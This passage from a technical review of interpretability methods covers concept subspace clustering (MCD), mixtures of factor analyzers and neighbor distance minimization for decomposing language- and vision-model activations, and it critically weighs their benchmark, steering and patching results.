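φ = φ¹ + φ² + … + φ^⊥

The length of each part, location by location, gives the concept map.

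For relevance, MCD uses the last layer before the classifier. After it, the network only averages over locations, takes the inner product with a weight vector w for each class, and adds a constant. The relevance of concept l to a prediction is φˡ · w, so

φ · w = φ¹ · w + φ² · w + … + φ^⊥ · w.

The completeness guarantee is that the relevances add up exactly to the class score, apart from the constant. No separate attribution method is needed. The guarantee also holds at each location before averaging, so the relevance maps add up too.

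The guarantee would hold for any independent subspaces, including random ones, because it follows from linear algebra and not from the clustering. Suppose φ = (3, 1) and w = (2, −1), so the class score is 5. With concepts along (1, 0) and (1, 1), φ is 2 times the first plus 1 times the second, and the relevances are 4 and 1. With concepts along (1, 0) and (0, 1), the relevances are 6 and −1. Both pairs add up to 5, but the relevance of (1, 0) changes from 4 to 6 because the other concept is different. Completeness means that the explanation accounts for the whole score, but it is not evidence that the concepts are the right ones.

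The split is also unique only if the subspaces are independent. Vielhaben and colleagues assume the weaker condition that no two subspaces overlap. The three lines in the plane meet this condition, but a vector can still be split among them in many ways. The difference between the two conditions should rarely matter in practice if the subspaces together have far fewer dimensions than the layer.

A second measure shows how much of the classifier's weight vector the concepts cover. The completeness score is

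η = 1 − ‖w^⊥‖²/‖w‖²

where w^⊥ is the part of w perpendicular to every concept. Vielhaben and colleagues added concepts until η reached 0.5, which leaves half of the squared length of w outside them. They compared SSC with k-means, with PCA, and with a version of MCD that rotates the SSC subspaces to be perpendicular. The activations came from a ResNet50 with improved training, ResNet50v2, on ten ImageNet classes.

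| Method | Dimensions per concept | Concepts needed for η = 0.5 | Distance between concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSC | 44.2 | 4.8 | 1.19 |
| SSC, made perpendicular | 44.2 | 4.8 | 1.57 |
| K-means, then PCA in each cluster | 74.7 | 2.7 | 0.83 |
| PCA alone | 1 | 146.7 | 1.57 |

The distance between two subspaces is the root mean square of their principal angles, in radians, and a distance of 1.57 means that they are perpendicular. Vielhaben and colleagues emphasise that PCA needs thirty times as many concepts as SSC, but PCA needs fewer dimensions in total, about 147 compared with about 212 for SSC. Having fewer concepts is useful only if readers can interpret each one.

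Half of w is well above chance for either method, since 212 random dimensions out of 2,048 would cover about 10 percent of it.

When concepts were blanked out, accuracy fell most steeply with SSC among the methods that found more than one relevant concept, ahead of k-means and ACE. With PCA and the perpendicular version of SSC, accuracy dropped after the first concept and then hardly changed. In one picture of a golden retriever, SSC separated the head from the fur, while both perpendicular methods treated them as one concept.

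K-means probably does better here than on the two lines because a ResNet's final activations are never negative. Points in the same subspace therefore cannot lie on opposite sides of the origin, so they are more likely to lie near a common centre. This advantage would disappear in a residual stream, where activations can be positive or negative.

MCD can also compare networks. With five concepts for station wagons, η was 0.89 for the original ResNet50, 0.84 for the vision transformer Swin-T, and 0.49 for ResNet50v2. Averaged over the ten classes, 30 concepts covered less of ResNet50v2's weight vectors than 3 concepts covered of the original ResNet50's. The two ResNets have the same architecture, so the difference must come from training.

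None of these experiments compared the concepts with labels. Names such as "windows" come from looking at the pictures, and a 44-dimensional subspace can contain much more than one name describes.

### Related and later work

*Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces* (Chormai, Herrmann and colleagues, 2022) chooses subspaces by their effect on the prediction instead of clustering activations. The method rotates the activation space into perpendicular subspaces. The relevance of a subspace is (Uᵀa)ᵀ(Uᵀc), where U holds the basis of the subspace, a is an activation and c describes how the output responds to small changes in a. The method looks for subspaces with high relevance, and a direction with large variance but no influence on the output adds no relevance.

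For basketball photographs in VGG16, they found four subspaces that correspond to the court, the outfits, the faces and the ball, nearly the same concepts SSCCD found. Requiring perpendicular subspaces evidently does not always merge concepts, so the poor results of perpendicular MCD may come from rotating the subspaces after clustering. However, this approach needs a prediction to explain, whereas clustering needs only activations.

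*Towards Compositionality in Concept Learning* (2024) also uses perpendicular subspaces. It alternates between clustering the data within a subspace, using k-means by angle, and adjusting the subspace to make the clusters tighter. It then removes the data's component in that subspace and repeats the process to find another. Each activation can therefore belong to a cluster in every subspace, whereas SSC gives it only one label.

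*Beyond Scalars* (2024) clusters activations by density instead of using linear subspaces. It reduces the 768-dimensional activations of vision transformers to a few dimensions, runs HDBSCAN, and gives each activation a degree of membership in every concept. The method can follow curved structures, but it depends on the initial reduction keeping the concepts apart.

*PaCE* (2024) applied elastic net subspace clustering to 10,000 vectors from LLaMA-2-13B, with the number of clusters set to 200. Each vector represented a named concept and came from texts written to evoke it, so the method grouped known concepts and did not have to discover any in ordinary text. The weights used to build each vector from the others formed clear blocks when displayed as a matrix. This is only mild evidence that the clusters are real, because ordering a matrix by its own clusters tends to produce such blocks.

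### Where the method breaks down

SSC needs the number of clusters as an input. In theory this is the number of separate pieces in the graph, and Soltanolkotabi and Candès estimate it from the largest gap between consecutive eigenvalues. But Elhamifar and Vidal say the estimate is often unreliable with noise, so they supplied the true number in their tests. The graph can also have too many pieces, because the points of a single subspace with four or more dimensions may split into groups with no edge between them. MCD instead adds clusters until η reaches a target, but the target is arbitrary.

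Overlapping subspaces are a different problem that more data may not solve. Elhamifar and Vidal generated three 4-dimensional subspaces in a 50-dimensional space and varied the angles between them and the number of points. Extra points reduced the errors to zero when the angles were large. At small angles, they slightly reduced the share of weight on wrong points but increased the number of wrong edges, and the final clustering got worse. SSC also assumes that each activation lies in just one subspace, which conflicts with superposition. A later section discusses this conflict and the use of the recovery guarantees to analyse sparse autoencoders.

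Finally, two groups can be easy to separate without forming two subspaces. In the earlier example with means 4 units apart, each group varies in all 4,096 dimensions, so both span the whole space and SSC has no smaller subspace to find. The problem remains even if both groups vary in only the same few dimensions.

The simplest case is the pair of lines x = 1 and x = −1, with seven points on each at heights from −3 to 3. The linear version can write (1, 2) as −1 times (−1, −2), a point on the wrong line. The affine version rules this out by requiring the weights to sum to 1, but it can still use points from the wrong line when writing a point at the end of a line. It minimizes the sum of the absolute values of the weights. Writing (1, 3) with points from its own line takes 1.2 times (1, 2) minus 0.2 times (1, −3), which gives a sum of 1.4. Taking (1, 2) and adding one sixth of the difference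 between (−1, 3) and (−1, −3) gives a smaller sum, 1.33.

Only the four end points have wrong edges here, so spectral clustering could probably still separate the lines. If the groups varied in 30 shared dimensions, nearly every point would be an end point, and wrong edges would be common. A typical point would be about 5.5 standard deviations from its group's mean, while the farthest of 5,000 other points in that direction would be only about 3.7 away. SSC separates groups by the directions in which their points vary, but these groups differ in where their centres are.

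## Many small regions, each with its own subspace

A mixture of factor analyzers (MFA) describes the data as many Gaussian regions, each with its own centre and low-dimensional subspace. It can therefore separate groups by where their centres are and by the directions in which their points vary. MFA can easily separate the lines x = 1 and x = −1, which produced wrong edges in the last section, because it can describe them as two regions with different centres and the same vertical subspace.

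Statisticians have had this model since the 1990s. Shafran and colleagues believe they were the first to apply it to language models.

### The model

Factor analysis explains the correlations among many variables by a few hidden factors. In an MFA, every region has its own set of factors. The model generates an activation x by picking region k with probability π_k and then computing

x = μ_k + W_k z + ε

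where μ_k is the region's centre, or centroid. The vector z holds the values of the factors, which are independent normal variables with variance 1. Each column of W_k, called a loading, gives the change in x when one factor increases by 1. The last term, ε, is noise that varies independently in each coordinate, and all regions share the same noise variances. If Ψ is the diagonal matrix of those variances, the covariance of region k is

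C_k = W_k W_kᵀ + Ψ.

Only the first term can produce correlations between coordinates.

A single loading has no meaning on its own, because rotating the factors changes the loadings but not the covariance. For any rotation Q, replacing W_k with W_kQ gives (W_kQ)(W_kQ)ᵀ = W_kQQᵀW_kᵀ = W_kW_kᵀ. In two dimensions, for example, the loadings (2, 0) and (0, 2) give the same covariance as (√2, √2) and (−√2, √2), so no amount of data could distinguish the two pairs. The data can determine only the subspace that the loadings span and how widely activations spread within it. Shafran and colleagues therefore interpret the subspace as a whole.

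### A different distance in each region

The probability that an activation came from region k, given its position, is the region's responsibility for it. By Bayes' theorem this is

r_k(x) = π_k N(x | μ_k, C_k) / Σⱼ πⱼ N(x | μⱼ, Cⱼ)

where N is the normal density. Apart from a constant, the logarithm of the numerator is

log π_k − ½ log |C_k| − ½ (x − μ_k)ᵀ C_k⁻¹ (x − μ_k).

The last term contains a squared distance that gives less weight to offsets in directions where the region is wide. Each region has its own covariance, so the same step can be short in one region and long in another.

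Suppose region A has its centre at (0, 0, 0), with variance 10 along the first dimension and 1 along the other two. This corresponds to one loading of (3, 0, 0) and noise of variance 1. Region B has its centre at (6, 4, 0), with variance 10 along the third dimension and 1 along the other two. The activation (6, 0, 0) is 6 units from A's centre and 4 from B's, so k-means would assign it to B. The MFA divides each squared distance by the variance in that direction, which gives 36/10 = 3.6 for A and 16/1 = 16 for B. If the two regions are equally common, A is about 490 times as likely as B.

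In *The EM Algorithm for Mixtures of Factor Analyzers*, Ghahramani and Hinton (1996) argue for learning clusters and subspaces together, partly because different features may be correlated in different clusters. Each cluster therefore needs its own measure of distance, and clusters may look better separated once each has its own measure. Learning both at once also gets around the circularity that Kriegel and colleagues described.

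ORCLUS also measures distance in each cluster's own directions, but it needs a full covariance matrix for every cluster. An MFA needs only the loadings and the noise variances, because

C⁻¹ = Ψ⁻¹ − Ψ⁻¹W(I + WᵀΨ⁻¹W)⁻¹WᵀΨ⁻¹.

With ten factors, the only matrix that takes significant computation to invert is 10 × 10. For 32,000 regions in 4,096 dimensions, the loadings contain 1.3 billion numbers, while full covariance matrices would contain 268 billion.

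The noise variances may also help with rogue dimensions. If one coordinate has a large variance in Ψ, offsets along it have little effect in any region, much as they would after standardising.

### Training

Ghahramani and Hinton fit the model by expectation–maximisation. Each iteration computes the responsibilities and the expected factor values under the current parameters, then solves linear equations for better parameters. Shafran and colleagues instead train the centroids, loadings, noise variances and region probabilities together, using gradient descent on small batches to maximise the average of log Σ_k π_k N(x | μ_k, C_k) over the activations.

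Training starts from the centres that k-means finds in a sample of 4 million activations, with equal region probabilities, random loadings and noise variances of 1. With randomly chosen activations as centres, training converged in about 26,000 steps instead of 28,000 but reached a worse likelihood. Completely random centres took 39,000 steps and often led to poor solutions. The result therefore depends on the starting centres. Because k-means uses Euclidean distance, a few high-variance directions could shape the initial regions, and later training might not undo that.

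The main study has 12 MFAs, three each for layers 6 and 18 of Gemma-2-2B and layers 8 and 22 of Llama-3.1-8B. The three at each layer have 1,000, 8,000 and 32,000 regions, with ten factors per region. Each MFA was trained on 100 million residual-stream activations from the Pile, a public collection of text.

A trained MFA approximates an activation by the centroid of its region plus a position within the region, μ_k + W_kẑ, where

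ẑ = (I + W_kᵀΨ⁻¹W_k)⁻¹W_kᵀΨ⁻¹(x − μ_k)

is the expected value of the factors. For the activation (6, 0, 0) in region A, ẑ is 1.8 and the approximation is (5.4, 0, 0). It falls short of 6 because the model attributes part of the offset to noise.

Shafran and colleagues measured the mean squared error of these approximations on 10 million activations from Wikipedia text. They compared the errors with those of published SAEs and k-means, which replaces each activation with its nearest cluster centre.

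| Model and layer | SAE | K-means, 32,000 centres | MFA, 1,000 regions | MFA, 32,000 regions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 6 | 0.592 | 1.104 | 1.098 | 0.800 |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 18 | 4.595 | 5.966 | 5.430 | 4.477 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 8 | 0.023 | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.004 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 22 | 0.038 | 0.066 | 0.064 | 0.045 |

An MFA with 1,000 regions does at least as well as k-means with 32,000 centres, although it stores only 11,000 vectors. That is good evidence that activations within a region vary mainly in a few shared directions.

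The comparison with SAEs is less clear. Shafran and colleagues write that the SAEs had lower error in every setting, but in their figures the largest MFA had lower error in two of the four. At layer 8 of Llama, even k-means with 1,000 centres had lower error than the SAE, so that SAE probably fits these activations badly.

An MFA can also fail on text unlike its training data, because it has to assign every activation to some region even if none of them fits. *Structuring Sparsity* (2026) points out that an MFA cannot represent a sum of contributions from several concepts, because it picks a single region for each activation. A later section discusses this.

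### What the regions contain

Shafran and colleagues sampled 50 regions from each of the 12 MFAs and had GPT-5-mini label each region from 25 typical contexts. Narrow regions contain one token or one fixed pattern, such as the word "National", while broad regions cover a theme with many different words, such as film genres.

Adding regions made more of them narrow. The shift was large in Gemma, but most of Llama's regions remained broad even when there were 32,000. Gemma's activations therefore seem to cluster largely by token, as Timkey and van Schijndel's results would suggest.

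Even when a region centres on a single word, its subspace can distinguish different uses of that word. One region in Gemma centres on "developing". Moving an activation along one loading makes the model more likely to produce words such as "symptoms" and "leukemia", while a second loading promotes "countries" and "nations", and a third promotes terms from drug research. In the "National" region, one loading promotes "League" and "Hockey", and another promotes "Commission" and "Congress".

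GPT-5-mini also labelled each loading as semantic if its pattern depended on meaning, or syntactic if it depended on form, such as capital letters or punctuation. Loadings were more often syntactic in narrow regions and semantic in broad ones, and larger MFAs had more semantic loadings overall. These labels are much less reliable than those for regions. Human annotators agreed perfectly on whether a region was broad or narrow, but their agreement on loadings was only 0.29, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Interpreting individual loadings is also questionable because rotating a region's loadings together doesn't change how well the model fits the data.

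A theme often extends over several regions. Shafran and colleagues linked each region to the ones with the nearest centroids and found, for example, separate regions for happiness and surprise in a neighbourhood about emotions. They conclude that nearby regions tend to have related meanings. They also had a language model compare a region with three of its neighbours, and told it to count themes as shared if they were clearly related, even if they were not the same. A match is therefore evidence that the regions have loosely related meanings, but not necessarily that they are pieces of one concept.

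A curved or widely spread concept may need many flat regions to cover it, so a researcher who studies one region may see only part of the concept. The MFA has no parameter that identifies which regions belong together. This problem is milder than in SAEs, because researchers can at least look for related regions among those with nearby centroids.

### How much of an activation people can interpret

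The interpretability fraction measures how much of a decomposition makes sense in context. It is the total length of the interpretable parts divided by the total length of all parts. On 50 activations per method, the average was 0.96 for MFAs with 8,000 regions and 0.29 for SAEs.

However, the two methods were tested differently. To judge the MFA's position within a region, graduate students compared the activation with its ten nearest neighbours in the region's subspace and with the ten farthest points. They counted the position as interpretable if the activation and its neighbours shared a concept that was absent or much weaker in the far points. For SAEs, a language model checked whether each active feature's existing description on the website Neuronpedia was relevant to the token and its context. A vague or wrong description would count against an SAE feature even if the feature was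 meaningful.

The MFA also has only two parts to judge, the centroid and the position within the region. Every centroid includes what all activations have in common, which makes it long and gives it a large weight. The gap of 0.67 is probably too large to come entirely from these differences, but the figures do not establish that an MFA is three times as interpretable as an SAE. They also exclude the part of the activation that the decomposition fails to reconstruct, which matters more for the MFA wherever its reconstruction is worse.

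### Finding variables the model uses

A more demanding test is whether changing the right part of an activation changes the model's answer as expected. Shafran and colleagues used two tasks from *MIB* (2025), a benchmark built on activation patching. One is RAVEL, which concerns the continent, country and language of an entity such as a city. The other is a multiple-choice task, which concerns the variable that represents the correct answer's position in the list of options.

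The MFA learns its regions without labels, but the test uses labels to select which parts of the activation to swap. Desiderata-based masking (DBM) makes this selection by learning a mask over a given set of directions. For PCA, SAEs and MFA, these are the directions each method finds, and for the DBM column below, they are the original coordinates. Distributed alignment search (DAS) uses the labels to learn the directions as well. All scores are percentages, and all but MFA's come from *MIB*.

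| Model | Task | PCA | SAE | MFA | DBM | DAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | Continent | 70.0 | 71.7 | 85.7 | 69.7 | 84.2 |
| | Language | 56.0 | 58.9 | 64.0 | 58.0 | 69.7 |
| | Country | 53.0 | 56.1 | 60.0 | 65.0 | 67.7 |
| | Multiple choice | 77.9 | 64.9 | 80.2 | 82.1 | 92.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Continent | 74.0 | 70.6 | 81.6 | 78.1 | 81.1 |
| | Language | 57.0 | 56.8 | 67.3 | 63.1 | 69.1 |
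| | Country | 54.0 | 57.6 | 62.8 | 60.4 | 64.1 |
| | Multiple choice | 74.3 | 65.6 | 70.5 | 75.0 | 91.7 |

MFA beat PCA and SAEs on every RAVEL task, and it narrowly beat DAS on continents in both models. DAS beat MFA on every other task, leading on multiple choice by 12 points in Gemma and 21 in Llama. The original coordinates also beat MFA on multiple choice in both models and on countries in Gemma, and PCA beat it on multiple choice in Llama. The original coordinates are a more useful comparison than SAEs because *MIB* found that SAE features generally failed to improve on them.

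These results come from small MFAs that Shafran and colleagues trained for the purpose, not from the large ones described above. They trained them separately for every layer, on activations from the benchmark's own training prompts. They used 25 or 50 regions for RAVEL and 100 or 250 for multiple choice, with 10 to 50 factors per region, and reported the best combination. The scores are therefore evidence that the model suits data from a known task, but little evidence about whether an MFA trained on general text would have a region or subspace for these variables.

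The table also shows only the best layer for each method. On continents in Gemma, MFA fell to 56 percent at layer 8, where the SAE scored 67 and the original coordinates 69.

### What the centroids miss

Shafran and colleagues repeated the test in Gemma with a mask that could select centroids but not loadings. The RAVEL scores hardly changed, at 86 for continent, 64 for language and 59 for country. The multiple-choice score fell from 80 to 39 percent.

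For continents, knowing the region is apparently enough, perhaps because places on one continent tend to fall in the same regions. It is not enough for the position of the correct answer if a region contains questions with the correct answer in every position. The positions then average out in the centroid, so only an activation's offset from the centroid can carry that information.

The earlier example of two groups with means 4 units apart shows how this can happen. An MFA can give each group its own region, in which case the centroids reveal the concept. It can also cover both groups with one region whose subspace includes the line between their means. The centroid then lies halfway between the groups, but position along the line still separates them almost perfectly.

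This matters for full-space clustering because k-means produces only centroids and assignments. The language model used a variable that the regions' subspaces captured but their centroids largely did not. A researcher who named each cluster after reading through it would probably have missed this variable. Different or more regions might have had centroids that separated the answer positions, so the result applies to these MFAs and not to clustering in general.

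Shafran and colleagues also tried a single factor analyzer, which has one subspace for the whole dataset and the same number of factors as one region of the MFA. It matched the MFA on RAVEL but reached only about 35 percent on multiple choice in both models. They take this as evidence that more complex settings require modeling each region separately.

The RAVEL result suggests that continent, country and language do not need a mixture. If the regions differ mainly along a few directions, one subspace containing those directions can hold the same information as the centroids.

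The multiple-choice result is weaker evidence for separate regions than it seems. A single factor analyzer with at most 50 factors has far fewer directions than an MFA with 100 or more regions. PCA also uses one set of directions for all the data, yet it reached 78 percent in Gemma and beat the MFA in Llama. DAS reached 92 percent in both models with one learned subspace, so the answer position has a good global subspace that the single factor analyzer did not find.

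### Steering

Steering means changing activations while a model generates text in order to bring out a concept. With an MFA, one can move an activation x part of the way to a centroid,

x′ = (1 − α)x + αμ,

or shift it within a region's subspace by adding Wv, where v sets the size and direction of the shift. The benchmark tests used only centroids.

Shafran and colleagues steered the models with 250 randomly chosen centroids or SAE features per layer as they continued the words "I think that". They tried 15 steering strengths with eight continuations each. GPT-4o-mini rated each continuation from 0 to 2 for fluency and for how well it matched a description of the concept. The score is the harmonic mean of the two ratings at the best strength. They also tested difference-in-means steering, which adds the difference between average activations with and without the concept.

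Centroids roughly doubled the median score of the other two methods in Gemma and raised it by about a third in Llama, where layer 8 was an exception. Using more regions did not consistently improve the results.

The absolute scores were low. In a preliminary test of 100 centroids and 100 SAE features at layer 18 of Gemma, the mean scores were 0.24 for the largest MFA and 0.195 for the SAE, a much smaller gap than between the medians. The type of intervention mattered about as much as the method. Adding a centroid to the activation, instead of moving the activation towards it, reduced the MFA's score to 0.124. A centroid is a position in activation space, so it doesn't make sense to add it as if it were a direction.

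Shafran and colleagues also compared MFA with prompting, which asks the model to include the concept, and with ReFT-r1, which learns one steering direction from labelled examples. In Gemma, MFA's concept ratings matched those of both, but they do not claim this for Llama. The fluency ratings were as follows, with the range for MFA covering its three sizes.

| Method | Gemma, layer 6 | Gemma, layer 18 | Llama, layer 8 | Llama, layer 22 |
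|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 1.01 | 1.01 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Difference in means | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| SAE | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.93 | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.86 |
| MFA | 0.84–0.87 | 0.85–0.90 | 0.90–0.94 | 0.89–0.95 |

MFA therefore outperforms SAEs only because it expresses the concept more strongly, though its text is less fluent. Prompting matched MFA's concept ratings in Gemma and produced more fluent text.

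The comparison with SAEs also depends on which concepts each method finds, because every centroid and feature was scored on its own description. A broad theme such as film genres may be easier to work into a sentence than a specific feature. *MAxBench* (Appapogu, Behrens and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by giving all methods the same concepts. In Gemma-3-1B, its retrained MFA scored above SAE features but below a PCA subspace fitted to examples of each concept.

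## Splitting the whole space into independent subspaces

An MFA places each activation in one region, and that region's subspace has to cover everything that varies there. Neighbor distance minimization (NDM) divides the activation space itself into subspaces, so every activation has a position in each one. Huang and Hahn (2025) developed NDM in *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* to find, without labels, the variables a language model uses, such as the previous token or the topic of a text.

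### Features that exclude one another

Huang and Hahn argue that whether features exclude one another may matter more for superposition than how rarely they are active. For example, the previous token cannot be both "the" and "of". A network can superpose a group of mutually exclusive features with little loss, since at most one of them is active at a time.

Features from different groups do occur together. For example, the previous token can be "the" whatever the topic is. Superposing token features on topic features would therefore often cause errors, so training should push the two groups into perpendicular directions. In the ideal case, each group has its own subspace, perpendicular to all the others, and superposition occurs only within a subspace. Each activation is then a sum of components from several subspaces, and each component lies on one of a few lines in its subspace.

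### The objective

NDM learns an orthogonal matrix R, which rotates the space and may also reflect it. It then cuts the rotated coordinates into S blocks. For N activations h₁ to h_N, the objective is

minimise (1/N) Σₛ Σₙ min_{m≠n} ‖(Rhₙ)ₛ − (Rh_m)ₛ‖ subject to RᵀR = I

where (Rhₙ)ₛ is the part of the rotated activation in block s. In words, NDM looks for the rotation that brings each activation closest to its nearest neighbour within each block. The neighbour can be a different activation in each block. The constraint on R stops NDM from reducing the distances simply by shrinking the data.

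Huang and Hahn illustrate the idea with three features in the xy plane and two more along the z axis. Suppose the three planar features point in directions 120 degrees apart and the other two point up and down. Points A and B below have the first planar feature at strengths 1 and 0.9, and C and D have the second at the same strengths.

| Point | x | y | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| B | 0.9 | 0 | −0.5 |
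| C | −0.5 | 0.87 | 0.8 |
| D | −0.45 | 0.78 | −0.4 |

The correct split puts x and y in one block and z in the other. In the xy plane, A and B are 0.1 apart, and so are C and D. Along z, the close pairs are A with C and B with D, also 0.1 apart. Every point therefore has a neighbour 0.1 away in each block, so the objective is 0.2.

If xz is one block and y is the other, A is close to B in x and to C in z, but no point is close to it in both. Its nearest neighbour in the xz block is 1.40 away, and the average nearest-neighbour distance over the four points is 1.29. The average in the y block is 0.04, slightly lower than it was in the z block, but the objective is still 1.33.

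More data widens the gap. Under the correct split, the points lie on a few lines, so the distance to the nearest neighbour shrinks in proportion to 1/N. Under the wrong split, they fill areas of the xz plane, so it shrinks only in proportion to 1/√N. With a hundred times as many points, the distance falls by a factor of 100 under the correct split but only 10 under the wrong one.

### Independence between blocks

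Real features may not form such tidy groups, so Huang and Hahn give a second justification. The total correlation of the blocks is

C = H(X₁) + … + H(X_S) − H(X₁, …, X_S)

where H is entropy and Xₛ is an activation's part in block s. It is zero when the blocks are independent, and for two blocks it equals their mutual information, which measures how much one reveals about the other. Rotation does not change the last term, so anything that lowers the entropies of the separate blocks also lowers the total correlation. Short distances to nearest neighbours indicate low entropy, because they mean that the points are concentrated.

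Suppose an activation has two independent coordinates, each +1 or −1 with equal probability. Each coordinate has an entropy of 1 bit, the pair has 2 bits, and the total correlation is 0. After a 45-degree rotation, each coordinate equals −√2, 0 or √2 with probabilities of ¼, ½ and ¼, so its entropy is 1.5 bits. The pair still has 2 bits, so the total correlation rises to 1 bit. The coordinates are now dependent because when one is zero, the other cannot be.

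The search for such rotations is older than language models. In independent subspace analysis (ISA), the data is an unknown linear mixture of several independent groups of variables, and the task is to recover the groups. Póczos and Lőrincz (2005), in *Independent Subspace Analysis Using k-Nearest Neighborhood Distances*, already used distances between neighbours to estimate the entropies. Szabó and Lőrincz (2007), in *Independent Subspace Analysis Can Cope with the ‘Curse of Dimensionality’*, first found one-dimensional components and then grouped the ones that depended on each other. With 20,000 samples, this method recovered hidden groups of two or three dimensions almost perfectly, but the whole space had only 18 or 20 dimensions.

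Two limitations of ISA also apply to NDM. First, at most one of the hidden groups can be Gaussian. If the two signs were normal variables with equal variance, the coordinates would be independent after any rotation, so the analysis could not identify the original axes. Second, the analysis determines each subspace only as a whole, so the individual coordinates within a block have no meaning of their own, just like the individual loadings of an MFA.

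Huang and Hahn describe NDM's link to total correlation as heuristic. Entropy depends on the logarithm of the neighbour distance, while NDM minimises the distance itself. Reducing a distance from 100 to 99 therefore improves the objective twice as much as reducing one from 1 to 0.5, although the second change lowers the entropy far more. In one split of GPT-2 Small, one block had 16 times the variance of another with the same number of dimensions, so blocks with large values probably influenced the rotation disproportionately. However, using the logarithm of the distance did not help in preliminary tests.

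### Choosing the blocks

Gradient descent can adjust the rotation but not the number or size of the blocks. NDM starts with many small blocks of equal size and trains the rotation for a while. It then estimates the mutual information between every pair of blocks and divides it by the number of dimensions in the pair. If the result is above a threshold, it merges the two blocks and from then on looks for neighbours in the combined block. Training continues until no pair is above the threshold.

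Merging keeps dependent concepts together even when a person would distinguish them. For example, a city's country determines its continent. Huang and Hahn chose not to test NDM on RAVEL, the benchmark on which MFA did well, because they expected many of its attributes to share a subspace.

### A test with known groups

The first tests used the toy network of Elhage and colleagues, which is trained to compress a list of features into fewer dimensions and then reconstruct it. Huang and Hahn used 40 features, in two groups of 20, and 12 dimensions. Each group had no active feature a quarter of the time and otherwise had one, with a strength between 0 and 1. The trained network left 6 percent of the variance unexplained and placed the two groups in perpendicular subspaces of five dimensions each.

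NDM then used only the 12-dimensional activations. It started with six blocks of two dimensions and ended with two blocks of six, each depending almost entirely on one group of features. It also found the right blocks in a test with four groups of 5, 15, 5 and 15 features. In that test, the normalised mutual information was about 0.5 for pairs of blocks from the same group and below 0.03 for all other pairs, so it was clear which blocks to merge.

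With 160 features in 32 dimensions and 400 in 64, a few blocks still mixed two groups. The rotation sometimes got stuck in a poor solution, even though Huang and Hahn randomly remixed pairs of blocks to prevent this. They also could not explain why the toy tests worked well only when NDM searched for neighbours among very few points. In GPT-2, searching among more points generally gave better results.

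### Tests on known circuits in GPT-2 Small

Nobody knows the true feature groups of a language model, but researchers have traced the circuits GPT-2 Small uses to solve a few simple tasks. Huang and Hahn used the circuits for two of these tasks. In one, the model should continue "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". In the other, it should continue "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a number above 32. From these circuits, they took five cases in which the residual stream at a particular layer and token is known to carry a particular variable.

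They patched one block at a time, using inputs where the variable differed, such as sentences with the two names in the opposite order. For the names, the effect Δ was the drop in the model's preference for the right name over the wrong one. For the years, it was the drop in the total probability of valid answers. If one block contains the variable, patching that block should have a large effect and patching the others almost none.

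The Gini coefficient, which economists use for inequality of income, summarises how concentrated the effects are:

G = Σᵢ Σⱼ |Δᵢ − Δⱼ| / (2S Σᵢ Δᵢ)

G is 0 if all S blocks have the same effect. If only one block has any effect, G reaches its maximum of 1 − 1/S, which is 0.75 for four blocks and 0.92 for 13. After looking at examples, Huang and Hahn set 0.6 as the threshold for a satisfactory result.

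A very large block would score well by containing nearly everything. They therefore also computed the coefficient after dividing each effect by the block's number of dimensions, and again after dividing it by the block's variance, since PCA can pack a lot of information into a few high-variance dimensions. NDM averaged 0.71 over the five tests and three versions of the coefficient. The better of two PCA splits averaged 0.38, and a random rotation and the original coordinates each averaged 0.21.

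The closest competitor, at 0.56, was a set of subspaces built by clustering SAE features.

| Variable | NDM: raw effect | NDM: per dimension | NDM: per variance | SAE: raw effect | SAE: per dimension | SAE: per variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous token, layer 4 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.44 | 0.60 |
| Subject's position, layer 6 | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.83 | 0.61 | 0.41 | 0.67 |
| Subject's position, layer 8 | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.38 | 0.73 | 0.39 | 0.54 |
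| Subject's name, layer 8 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.79 | 0.74 | 0.31 | 0.54 |
| Starting year, layer 9 | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.78 | 0.71 | 0.56 | 0.61 |

For both layer 8 variables, the raw effects were more concentrated in the SAE subspaces than in NDM's blocks. For the position of the subject (the person who gives the drink), this remained true after dividing by variance. After dividing by the number of dimensions, the effects were much more concentrated in NDM's blocks for both variables, so large subspaces probably explain much of the SAE advantage. The SAE split had seven to nine subspaces per layer, compared with 11 to 13 for NDM.

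The result was clearest for the previous token. Patching one block of 64 dimensions reduced the model's preference for the right name by 3.60 on its internal scale, and no other block reduced it by more than 0.03. For the starting year, patching one block lowered the probability of valid answers by 30 percentage points, and the next most important block lowered it by 5 points.

Huang and Hahn compared 24 training settings on these same five tests, and 0.71 is the best score. The median setting scored 0.63. The SAE score is also the best of several, and 22 of the 24 NDM settings beat it, so NDM's ranking above the SAE looks fairly secure. The exact score is less certain, since the best result was 0.61 when Huang and Hahn trained on OpenWebText, a collection similar to GPT-2's own training data. All these figures depend on subspace patching as a test, and a later section discusses doubts about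 it.

### What the blocks encode

To interpret a block, Huang and Hahn picked an activation and searched about 1.2 million others for those pointing in nearly the same direction within that block. They then read the texts these came from and looked for what the matches had in common. For one occurrence of the word "a" at layer 4, the matches in one block were all on the word "a". In a second block, the matches all followed "under". In a third, they came from about the same position in the text, and in a fourth, they came from text about licences and permission.

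Each of these blocks kept encoding the same kind of information on other inputs, so someone who understands a few examples from a block has a good idea of what the rest will be about. This is the main advantage over a list of separate SAE features. However, Huang and Hahn interpreted the blocks themselves and did not have independent raters check their interpretations.

The blocks at layer 4 separate variables less cleanly than the four examples suggest. Five of the 11 blocks, which together have 512 of the 768 dimensions, encode the last few tokens in slightly different ways. One 64-dimensional block indicates that an uncommon token has occurred before, but otherwise encodes the current token, so it may mix two variables.

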